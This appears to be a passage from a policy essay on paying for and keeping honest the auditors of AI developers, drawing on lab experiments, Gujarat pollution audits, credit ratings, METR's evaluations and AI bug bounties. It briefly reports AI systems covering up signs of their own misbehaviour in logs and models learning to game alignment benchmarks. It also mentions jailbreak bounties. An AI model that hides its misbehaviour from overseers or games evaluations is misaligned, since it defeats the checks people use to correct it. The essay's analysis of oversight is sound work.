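If audits catch 50% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of careful developers, a fine of 20 works only if audits reach half of the developers, up from two in five without false alarms. Each careful developer would then lose an average of 1 per round to undeserved fines. AI audits can make such mistakes. The failure rates for medical chatbots changed substantially when a second team changed the format of the questions, so a fine based on the first figure could have been unfair.

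In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019) gave 240 people in Hamburg figures that were right half the time and let them buy more accurate ones. Full accuracy cost 0.4 tokens a period in some groups and 2 in others, out of an endowment of 22. Players bought about half of the available accuracy at the low price and roughly a quarter at the high one. Almost nobody chose 75% accuracy, even though it would often have been the cheapest way to deter free riders, so the buyers probably cared about not punishing an innocent person. Those who bought nothing mostly refrained from punishing. The people in Bonn had no way to check their information, so they may have been less reckless than they looked.

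Nicklisch and colleagues call monitoring a "third-order public good" because someone who contributes, and is even willing to punish, can still leave others to pay for finding violations. The price of information mattered most when players could see who had paid for it. Contributions in those groups averaged 15.3 tokens at the low price but 9.4 at the high one, even though full accuracy cost less than a tenth of each player's endowment.

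The quality of information also affects which kind of enforcement people want. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could move between communities with different rules. They tended to prefer a central authority when they couldn't see contributions clearly and peer punishment when they could. Since outsiders know little about what happens inside AI companies, this finding gives some support for a standing inspectorate.

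### Patrols in Ethiopian forests

People outside laboratories sometimes spend their own time and effort monitoring each other. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each shared a forest. They used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do, and a survey to measure how much members monitored the forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better, and monitoring was a key way those members got others to comply.

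Groups that cooperate well may differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone can't prove that monitoring saved the trees. Rustagi checks this in a later paper, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*. The benefits of rules and civic-minded enforcers appeared among young broadleaf trees, which cattle like to eat, but not among conifers, which cattle avoid. Better soil or rainfall would presumably have helped both. Rustagi concludes that a forest needs both formal rules and people willing to enforce them.

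The forest users had some advantages over AI auditors. They lived off the forest they guarded, and they could enter it without asking permission, whereas an outside auditor needs the developer's permission to inspect its internal systems.

### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Paying auditors for every violation they find tends to backfire as a way for governments to make them look harder, according to the model in *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024).

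Auditors in their model choose whether to be thorough or superficial. A thorough auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but ends up 1 worse off than a superficial one, which catches none. Companies can tell which kind they face, and many behave safely only when the auditor is thorough, but the government can't tell the two apart. Paying every auditor the same flat amount doesn't help, since superficial auditors still end up better off. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. Under "Adversarial Incentives", an auditor receives a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Under "Vigilant Incentives", the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. When the payment is 1.2 and companies adapt to their auditor, the auditors' earnings are as follows.

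| | Thorough auditor | Superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Payment with clawback | 0.2 | 0 |

The thorough auditor earns no bounties because its presence has already made the companies behave. It gives up, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Large enough bounties can attract thorough auditors for a while in a market full of violations. With a bounty of 1.2, a thorough auditor would lose money even if every company were unsafe, since it would collect only 0.72 on average and its costs are 1. With a bounty of 2, it would make a profit until the companies reformed. Mixing the schemes doesn't help much either. Auditing still worked when bounties made up 10% of the payments but broke down at 20%.

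Rewards for catching violations looked better in the game that Agarwal and colleagues analysed than they do in this model, because their solver has to act without knowing whether an audit is coming. The companies in this model see what kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave. An unannounced test of a public chatbot is closer to the game Agarwal and colleagues analysed, while a developer that has negotiated the terms of an audit for months is closer to this model.

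Payment with clawback can also cause what Bova and colleagues call overregulation, meaning that auditors slow companies down when society would prefer them to take the risk. In the basic model, a company that skips precautions works $s$ times as fast but has a chance $r$ of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Precautions are worthwhile for society only if

$$(1-r)\,s < 1.$$

If skipping safety precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the risk of disaster has to exceed a third before requiring those precautions is justified. If it makes the company four times as fast, the risk has to exceed three quarters. Bova and colleagues use large language models as an illustration, assuming a risk of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed, and find that auditing would mostly be overregulation.

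That conclusion is startling when the chance of disaster is 50%. It follows from the assumption that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, overregulation is no longer much of a concern and bigger payments to auditors become worthwhile. That version is surely the relevant one for AI systems that give medical advice or could attack other companies' computers.

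Paying auditors to be ready, whether or not they catch anyone, resembles the fee that sustained the punishment funds. But a clawback works only if the government eventually learns what the auditors missed, so it needs its own investigators, and someone has to fund them too. The scheme also became less effective when Bova and colleagues modeled 10 AI companies instead of 50, which is closer to the number at the frontier.

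### What an AI audit can detect now

In all these models, a competent auditor would recognise a violation on seeing one. That assumption is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether a chatbot treats two groups of patients differently, but it may not be reasonable for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such risks, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but training may just have taught the models to do well on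 the benchmarks. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

The evidence may also be unreliable. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up signs of their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as critical security systems. An auditor who reads an altered log could miss a violation even if the developer had not lied.

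Nobody knows the detection rate, $d$ in the inspection condition, for these risks. If it is below one in five, auditing every developer in the earlier example would still fail to deter violations, and hiring more auditors to repeat the same checks would waste money. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence for or against them. Funding this work might not produce a verdict on any company for some time, but it could raise the detection rate of every later audit.

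Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. That way, developers could copy one another's safety methods, outside scientists could join the debate over standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly. METR carries out these investigations, so it has an interest in seeing more of them, but publication at least lets others check whether they were worth the money. Cotra admits that full openness isn't realistic. The Hugging Face report explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code behind the analysis.

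The case for the simpler audits still stands. A regulator can require a company to keep proper logs or test its models before release, and an auditor can check that it did. The open-ended research is harder to fund because rivals would learn as much from the published results as the developer that paid for the work.

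## Does an auditor report honestly when the audited company pays?

If a developer pays for its own audit, nobody else has to, which seems to solve the free-rider problem. But a company that chooses its auditor can replace one whose reports it dislikes. It is hard to measure how much less honest this makes AI auditors, because few outsiders can repeat their audits. The effect is easier to measure for factory smoke, because a second inspector can sample the same chimney.

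### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the pollution regulator an annual audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to sample its wastewater and chimney gases. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking measurements at all.

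Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strip them of their certificates for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. That limit evidently did little good, perhaps because an auditor who had to leave one plant still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired by the next.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues moved a randomly chosen half of them to a new system with four features:

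- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

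Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The table combines eight pollutants and is based on the researchers' estimates.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat readings within the limit | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays its auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

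The new system cut false passes by about four fifths. Around 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and adjusting for this lowers the reduction to about two thirds.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report numbers just below the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to pick one that passes without attracting attention. Some invention continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' dust readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

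Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 out of 34 in the second year), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. They found that the same firm's auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new system, which means that bad auditors can't explain the difference.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Only water pollution clearly improved, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the difference.

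This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. About one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off in the year before the study. Honest audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator read the reports and could shut the plants down.

### What made the auditors honest?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and accuracy bonuses together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The four measures also support one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat readings alone would leave auditors dependent on plants that prefer lenient auditors. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

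A simple condition shows how they fit together. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly if

$$qL > pV + k$$

where $q$ is the chance that someone exposes a false report, $L$ what the auditor would then lose, $p$ the chance that an honest but unwelcome report costs it the client, $V$ the value of that client's future business, and $k$ the money it saves by skipping the work. Random assignment brings $p$ close to zero, repeat readings raise $q$, and bonuses raise $L$.

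The bonuses alone can't have made auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 rupees, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500. Even an auditor certain of being caught would have kept more money by inventing the readings. Many auditors must have feared losing their certificates or their places in the scheme, or else preferred to do the job properly once the fee covered it. The bonuses still seem to have helped, because reported pollution at the new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but all those plants got them at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

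The experiment is good evidence that central payment can be part of an honest system. But the money in the pool was raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether the plants would have funded the pool themselves.

### Credit ratings

Most companies that issue bonds pay a credit rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that while only Moody's charged the companies, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds that were expected to bring S&P larger fees or had weaker credit.

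Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison from 2011, in which Strobl and Xia looked at companies rated by both a company-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Concern for reputation can push an auditor toward honesty even when the audited company pays. In 2003 the Federal Reserve economists Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies were delaying bad news to protect important clients, bond prices should have fallen well before the downgrades. The economists found little sign of this and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more informative after an investor-paid rival started rating the same companies. An honest auditor can therefore improve a competitor's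 work, which is another benefit that nobody pays it for.

The threat of lawsuits has worked less well. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue American rating agencies. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that the agencies then gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. An auditor that fears being sued for missing a problem can protect itself by reporting problems too readily, which harms careful companies.

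Reputation works best at keeping auditors honest when mistakes come to light and no single client matters much. An ordinary company's bonds either pay or default, so a wrong credit rating tends to show, and a big rating agency rates thousands of companies. Auditors of frontier AI have perhaps half a dozen possible clients. If an auditor wrongly says that a developer could keep control of its models, years may pass before anything reveals the mistake.

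American companies still pay their own financial auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress set up a body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The law raised the chance of being caught, $q$ in the condition above, and the loss from being caught, $L$, but didn't change who pays.

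### Four levers over an AI auditor

A plant in Gujarat could reward its auditor only with money, but an AI developer can also grant or refuse future access, give away computing credits, and control what the auditor publishes.

Accenture is the main example of an auditor that depends on fees. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when Anthropic hired it to test its models. Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss such an important customer, so each company depends on the other.

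METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it needs access from developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models' abilities. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could still test Claude as a customer, but it would lose much of what makes its work unusual. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

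The commentator SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas METR's researchers know Anthropic can remove them. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The comparison with banking does seem too generous, because a bank examiner who finds a serious problem has the backing of a government.

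Gyges also objects to METR's free computing credits, which are worth a lot of money. But the $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation was less than 1% of the $71 million that METR raised in the months before and the weeks after. METR could have paid that amount itself and removed the doubt. Paying for the computing in all its research would be much more expensive and would give donors' money to the companies under investigation.

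The evidence so far doesn't suggest that METR keeps quiet to protect its access. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. METR did agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The published disagreement shows that an auditor can deliver some bad news. It is harder to know whether METR would have used stronger words if it had nothing to lose, because no second team has repeated its assessment, as the engineering colleges repeated the audits in Gujarat.

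### Vetoes and redactions

A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if its auditors are honest. Suppose they write ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and the developer blocks two of those four. The public then sees eight reviews, of which 25% are unfavourable instead of 40%.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' October 2026 review. They made minor wording changes after Anthropic commented but didn't change their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing the veto. Anthropic didn't use it, but this offers limited reassurance because the public would only see reviews that weren't vetoed.

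Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the newer arrangement, which gives six METR researchers employee-level access, five days before that review appeared. According to Dmytro Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't block publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it can't reveal what was removed.

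That last right matters because redactions can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For that assessment, Anthropic had the broader right to redact anything non-public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four developers. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the developers had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

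Anthropic said the evidence was missing because it could help other developers move faster, which is the free-rider problem again. That reason may be sincere, and a slower race may be safer, but it also makes the most valuable evidence the least likely to be published.

METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A dust reading is either near the true figure or not, but two honest people can disagree about what a company's internal data imply, so bias can enter without anyone lying. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs. The auditors in their study became much more honest when the incentives changed, so incentives matter too. But those auditors spent about a day at each plant per visit,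 whereas embedded evaluators may work among a developer's staff for months.

### The evaluators' own standard

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked for at least five things:

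- evaluators that developers neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings;
- several evaluation organisations at each developer, free to say where they disagree;
- openness about methods, findings and terms of access, with a time limit on the redaction process and redactions only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy;
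- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff.

Accenture would probably fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. METR comes closer. Anthropic partly meets the second by working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as well as METR and Accenture. The fourth is the hardest to meet. The letter calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report but doesn't identify a funder. Some signatories work for organisations that hope to do these evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. These organisations would benefit from more access and secure funding, though the conditions would also limit how they could earn money.

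The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's longer standard, as an example of terms that developers and evaluators could adopt. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a conflict-of-interest checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes that the forum's members are independent. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors backed the groups that check on oil companies. After the essay came out, people involved in the project pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 as evidence of their safeguards. Bak-Coleman (2026) responded with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which goes through the standard clause by clause.

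The most convincing objection is that AEF-1's checklist covers jobs evaluators hold with the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not jobs they have just left or hope to get. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No". Another METR contributor had recently left OpenAI before working on a report that covered it. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

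Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general. Questions about past jobs and current applications would still be easy to add to the checklist. A ban on everyone with recent ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise used by American heart associations, whose panel members can discuss a subject in which they have a competing interest but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

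Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is also weak on auditors' ties to competitors. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the evaluation. An auditor partly owned by a rival might be too harsh on the company it inspects, or people might dismiss a fair criticism because of the connection.

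Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' need for future access either. The second essay describes a hypothetical evaluator who writes a favourable report partly for fear of not being invited back. Disclosure doesn't remove that fear, and a standard adopted by evaluators can't make a developer keep giving them access. In Gujarat the plants had to accept whichever auditor they were assigned. A clearinghouse could assign auditors to AI developers in the same way, but only if the developers couldn't refuse them.

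### Is donated money independent?

With donations, as with Gujarat's central pool, the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly. But the pool paid a fixed fee whatever the auditor found, while donors can stop giving. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Suppose an auditor gets a third of its income from employees of one developer, who hold the developer's shares and give away a fixed proportion of their wealth. If a critical report lowered the share price by 10%, the auditor would lose only about 3% of its income, which is a weak reason to soften a finding. It has a stronger reason if the donors might take offence and stop giving, because it would then lose a third of its income. Transluce receives more than a third of its revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI combined, so it could face some of this pressure even though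 the donors attach no conditions. Many of them probably give because they want their employers watched, but an auditor can't be sure how they will feel after a damaging report.

Donors also choose which problems to fund, and people who work at AI companies may favour evaluators who share their view of which risks matter. An organisation could then report honestly on everything it studies but have no funding for questions that don't interest its donors, such as how often a chatbot sends an asthma patient home.

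METR's rule against donations from employees of frontier AI companies addresses the most direct connection, but indirect ones are harder to rule out. Gyges reports that METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND, and that the programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. There may be an innocent explanation, since so few organisations do this kind of work that a programme wanting to fund it would have had little choice.

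METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results, but METR would then be choosing and paying its own auditor.

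## Can bug bounties pay for red-teaming?

A developer that hires one auditor can pick a lenient one. It has less control over who examines its system if it runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that fall within published rules. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and AI developers now use them for some of their red-teaming. The punishers in the experiments spent their own money, whereas bounties pay people for contributing to a public good, at least when they succeed in finding flaws.

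### From the rules to the payment

The company first publishes the scope, meaning which products people may test, which kinds of flaw count and how much it pays for each. A researcher (anyone who looks for flaws) then sends in a private report, ideally with steps to reproduce the problem. Staff triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. If it is, the company pays the researcher, fixes the flaw, and decides whether and when the researcher may publish.

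Most bug reports sent to Google don't lead to a confirmed bug in a product, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) analysed more than 480,000 reports to Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounties for others. Only 18.5% of the reports to paying programmes earned money, partly because only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. Of the 31,754 people who had ever sent a report, 17.5% had been paid, and the top 100 earned 44% of the money.

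Suppose 100 people each spend 40 hours looking for flaws, and each has a 5% chance of winning $20,000. On average, five win, so the company pays $100,000 for 4,000 hours of work, or $25 an hour, and the other 95 earn nothing. If they are all looking for the same flaw and only the first finder wins, the company pays at most $20,000, or $5 an hour.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a new safety filter. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, and it paid $55,000 to the four who completed every level. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants, 335 of whom were unpaid. Many of them presumably enjoyed it or hoped to get noticed, but an industry can't rely on those motives to get dull work done.

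If 95 skilled people attack a product and find nothing, that is evidence about its safety, and an auditor would charge for producing it. A bounty program pays only for discoveries and usually leaves no record of how hard anyone tried.

### How people respond to prizes and crowds

A bigger crowd doesn't guarantee that somebody finds the flaw. In the model that Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, analyse, each person knows what searching would cost them and searches only if their expected winnings cover it. One finder, chosen at random if there are several, receives the prize $V$. If each searcher succeeds with probability $q$, and $c$ is the lowest cost at which anyone will search, then in a very large crowd the average number of finders, $\lambda$, satisfies

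$$qV\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}=c$$

and the chance that somebody finds the flaw is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. Take the $20,000 prize and the 5% chance again, and suppose nobody will give up 40 hours for less than $500. About 32 people then search, and the chance of success is about 80%. Inviting another thousand people would hardly change this, because each extra searcher makes the others less likely to win. Gersbach and colleagues show that a larger crowd can even lower the chance of success. Only people who would search for nothing remove the ceiling.

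Crowds are more useful for real products, which have many flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that those with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. But each researcher soon ran out of flaws to find, and a programme ten times as old as another produced discoveries at roughly 40% of the younger one's rate.

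Bigger rewards attract better work. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the six months after the increase with the eighteen months before it.

| Type of flaw | Found per month, before | After | Average payment, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
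| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The number of exceptionally good reports rose by a larger percentage than the payment for them, although the estimate is very uncertain. The number of severe flaws reported rose much less relative to payment. Google's monthly bill for severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, so each additional one cost about $17,000. That is more than the average payment suggests, though it may still be cheap for Google. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards saw no significant increase in discoveries, which supports the idea that higher rewards caused the increase, though Wang and colleagues don't rule out other causes.

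The number of newcomers stayed about the same after the increase, but a few of them were unusually productive. Some may have come from other companies' programmes. In Maillart and colleagues' data, an existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for each new programme that opened that month. If a developer attracts a rival's best testers by raising its prizes, its own products get safer but the rival's get less attention, so the public gains less than the developer's figures imply.

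### What AI developers pay for

The largest prizes go to jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in 2024. It later raised the maximum to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past an unreleased safety system and could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five dangerous biology questions with a single prompt. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award to anyone who came second.

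In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was making this a permanent private programme and doubling the prize to $50,000. Participants apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prize, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards held or OpenAI quietly paid someone who broke them.

OpenAI's public safety bounty covers agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways to get around its account controls, according to OpenAI's announcement of March 2026. It excludes jailbreaks. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's digest of a SecurityWeek article (*OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). Anthropic opened its security bounty to the public in May 2026 (Blockchain.News, *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*, 2026). It also closed its separate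 channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and its notice on HackerOne (2026) now directs those reports to the bounty.

Google started a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, with a basic reward of up to $20,000 that bonuses can raise to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). By then Google had paid over $430,000 for AI flaws under an older programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $400,000 in rewards from one invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, which produded over 70 reports. If the $430,000 includes that event, Google had paid very little through its open offer.

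Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its bounties in 2025. Yearly totals like these show outsiders that people are looking for flaws, but an audit report would also include how well the products did when tested.

Companies have practical reasons to limit bounties to invited testers. Zrahia and colleagues found that private programmes on Bugcrowd received a higher share of new, valid reports than public ones, although their activity declined over time. A private programme also keeps dangerous jailbreaks away from the public. But the company chooses the testers, sets the questions and can forbid publication, so it keeps much of the control it would give up in an open bounty.

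### Harms that aren't bugs

Security flaws suit bounties because one demonstration is usually enough to prove one. If an attacker can read a stranger's email, nobody needs to measure how often the attack works. Bad medical advice is harder to prove, as the dispute over the Mount Sinai study showed. A single alarming answer from ChatGPT Health would have been little evidence of how often it understated emergencies.

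To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time. This keeps staff from investigating flukes, but the same threshold would exclude a report of a chatbot that wrongly sent home one asthma patient in ten. Bounties could also miss unequal treatment of two groups, which may not be visible in any single answer.

Twitter offered a bounty for finding this kind of harm in 2021. It published the code it had used to crop photos and gave people a week to find harmful biases, with a first prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and showed that the program favoured ones that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Judges scored entries by the harm they revealed and the quality of the evidence. This scoring method worked for a small contest about one program. Twitter disbanded much of the team that ran the contest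 after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

The Algorithmic Justice League's report *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022) recommended that bug bounty programmes accept reports of social harms as well as technical faults, and that they recruit people from the affected communities. Those people may notice problems that a security specialist would miss, but they often can't spend 40 hours searching without pay.

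Google has declined to pay bounties for problems with what a model says. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a vulnerability bounty is the wrong format for such problems. That view is defensible, but it leaves researchers with no reward for finding much of what worries the public.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw more broadly, as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. This would cover an asthma error in a tool that promises to judge urgency. But the developer writes the statement of intent, so it can reduce its liability by promising less. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues' *FLARE-AI* (2026) also counts breaches of implicit safety policies as flaws, which is fairer to users but gives the staff who decide on payment more to argue about.

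### The flood of machine-written reports

Bug bounties depend on reports taking more effort to write than to check. Language models have reversed this. Suppose a model can write reports for almost nothing, 1% of them are correct, and each correct one earns $1,000. The sender then earns an average of $10 per report. If each report takes two hours to check, the recipient spends 200 hours for every real flaw.

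Curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and servers worldwide, started a bug bounty in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In 2025 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell below 5%, and curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, wanted to remove the incentive to send worthless reports.

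The rubbish did stop. By April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, and people were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all of them involving AI, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). It isn't clear how much ending the bounty helped, because the models were improving at the same time. Developers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better models caused much of it.

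Google's experience suggests that money still matters. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty for open-source software, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). It promised an update in early 2027. In May 2026 it had already begun to pay more for quality and real-world impact in its Android and Chrome programmes (ThaiCERT, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, 2026). Google paid for reports and still got many invalid ones, whereas curl got mostly good reports without paying. This comparison of two programmes isn't an experiment, but the difference is what one would expect if prizes attract people who send guesses.

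A deposit could filter out the guesses. If a sender loses $20 for an invalid report, the machine in the example above loses about $10 per report on average, while a researcher who is right 15% of the time still gains over $130. But $20 means more to a student in a poor country than to a professional, and any sender has to trust the company to judge the report fairly.

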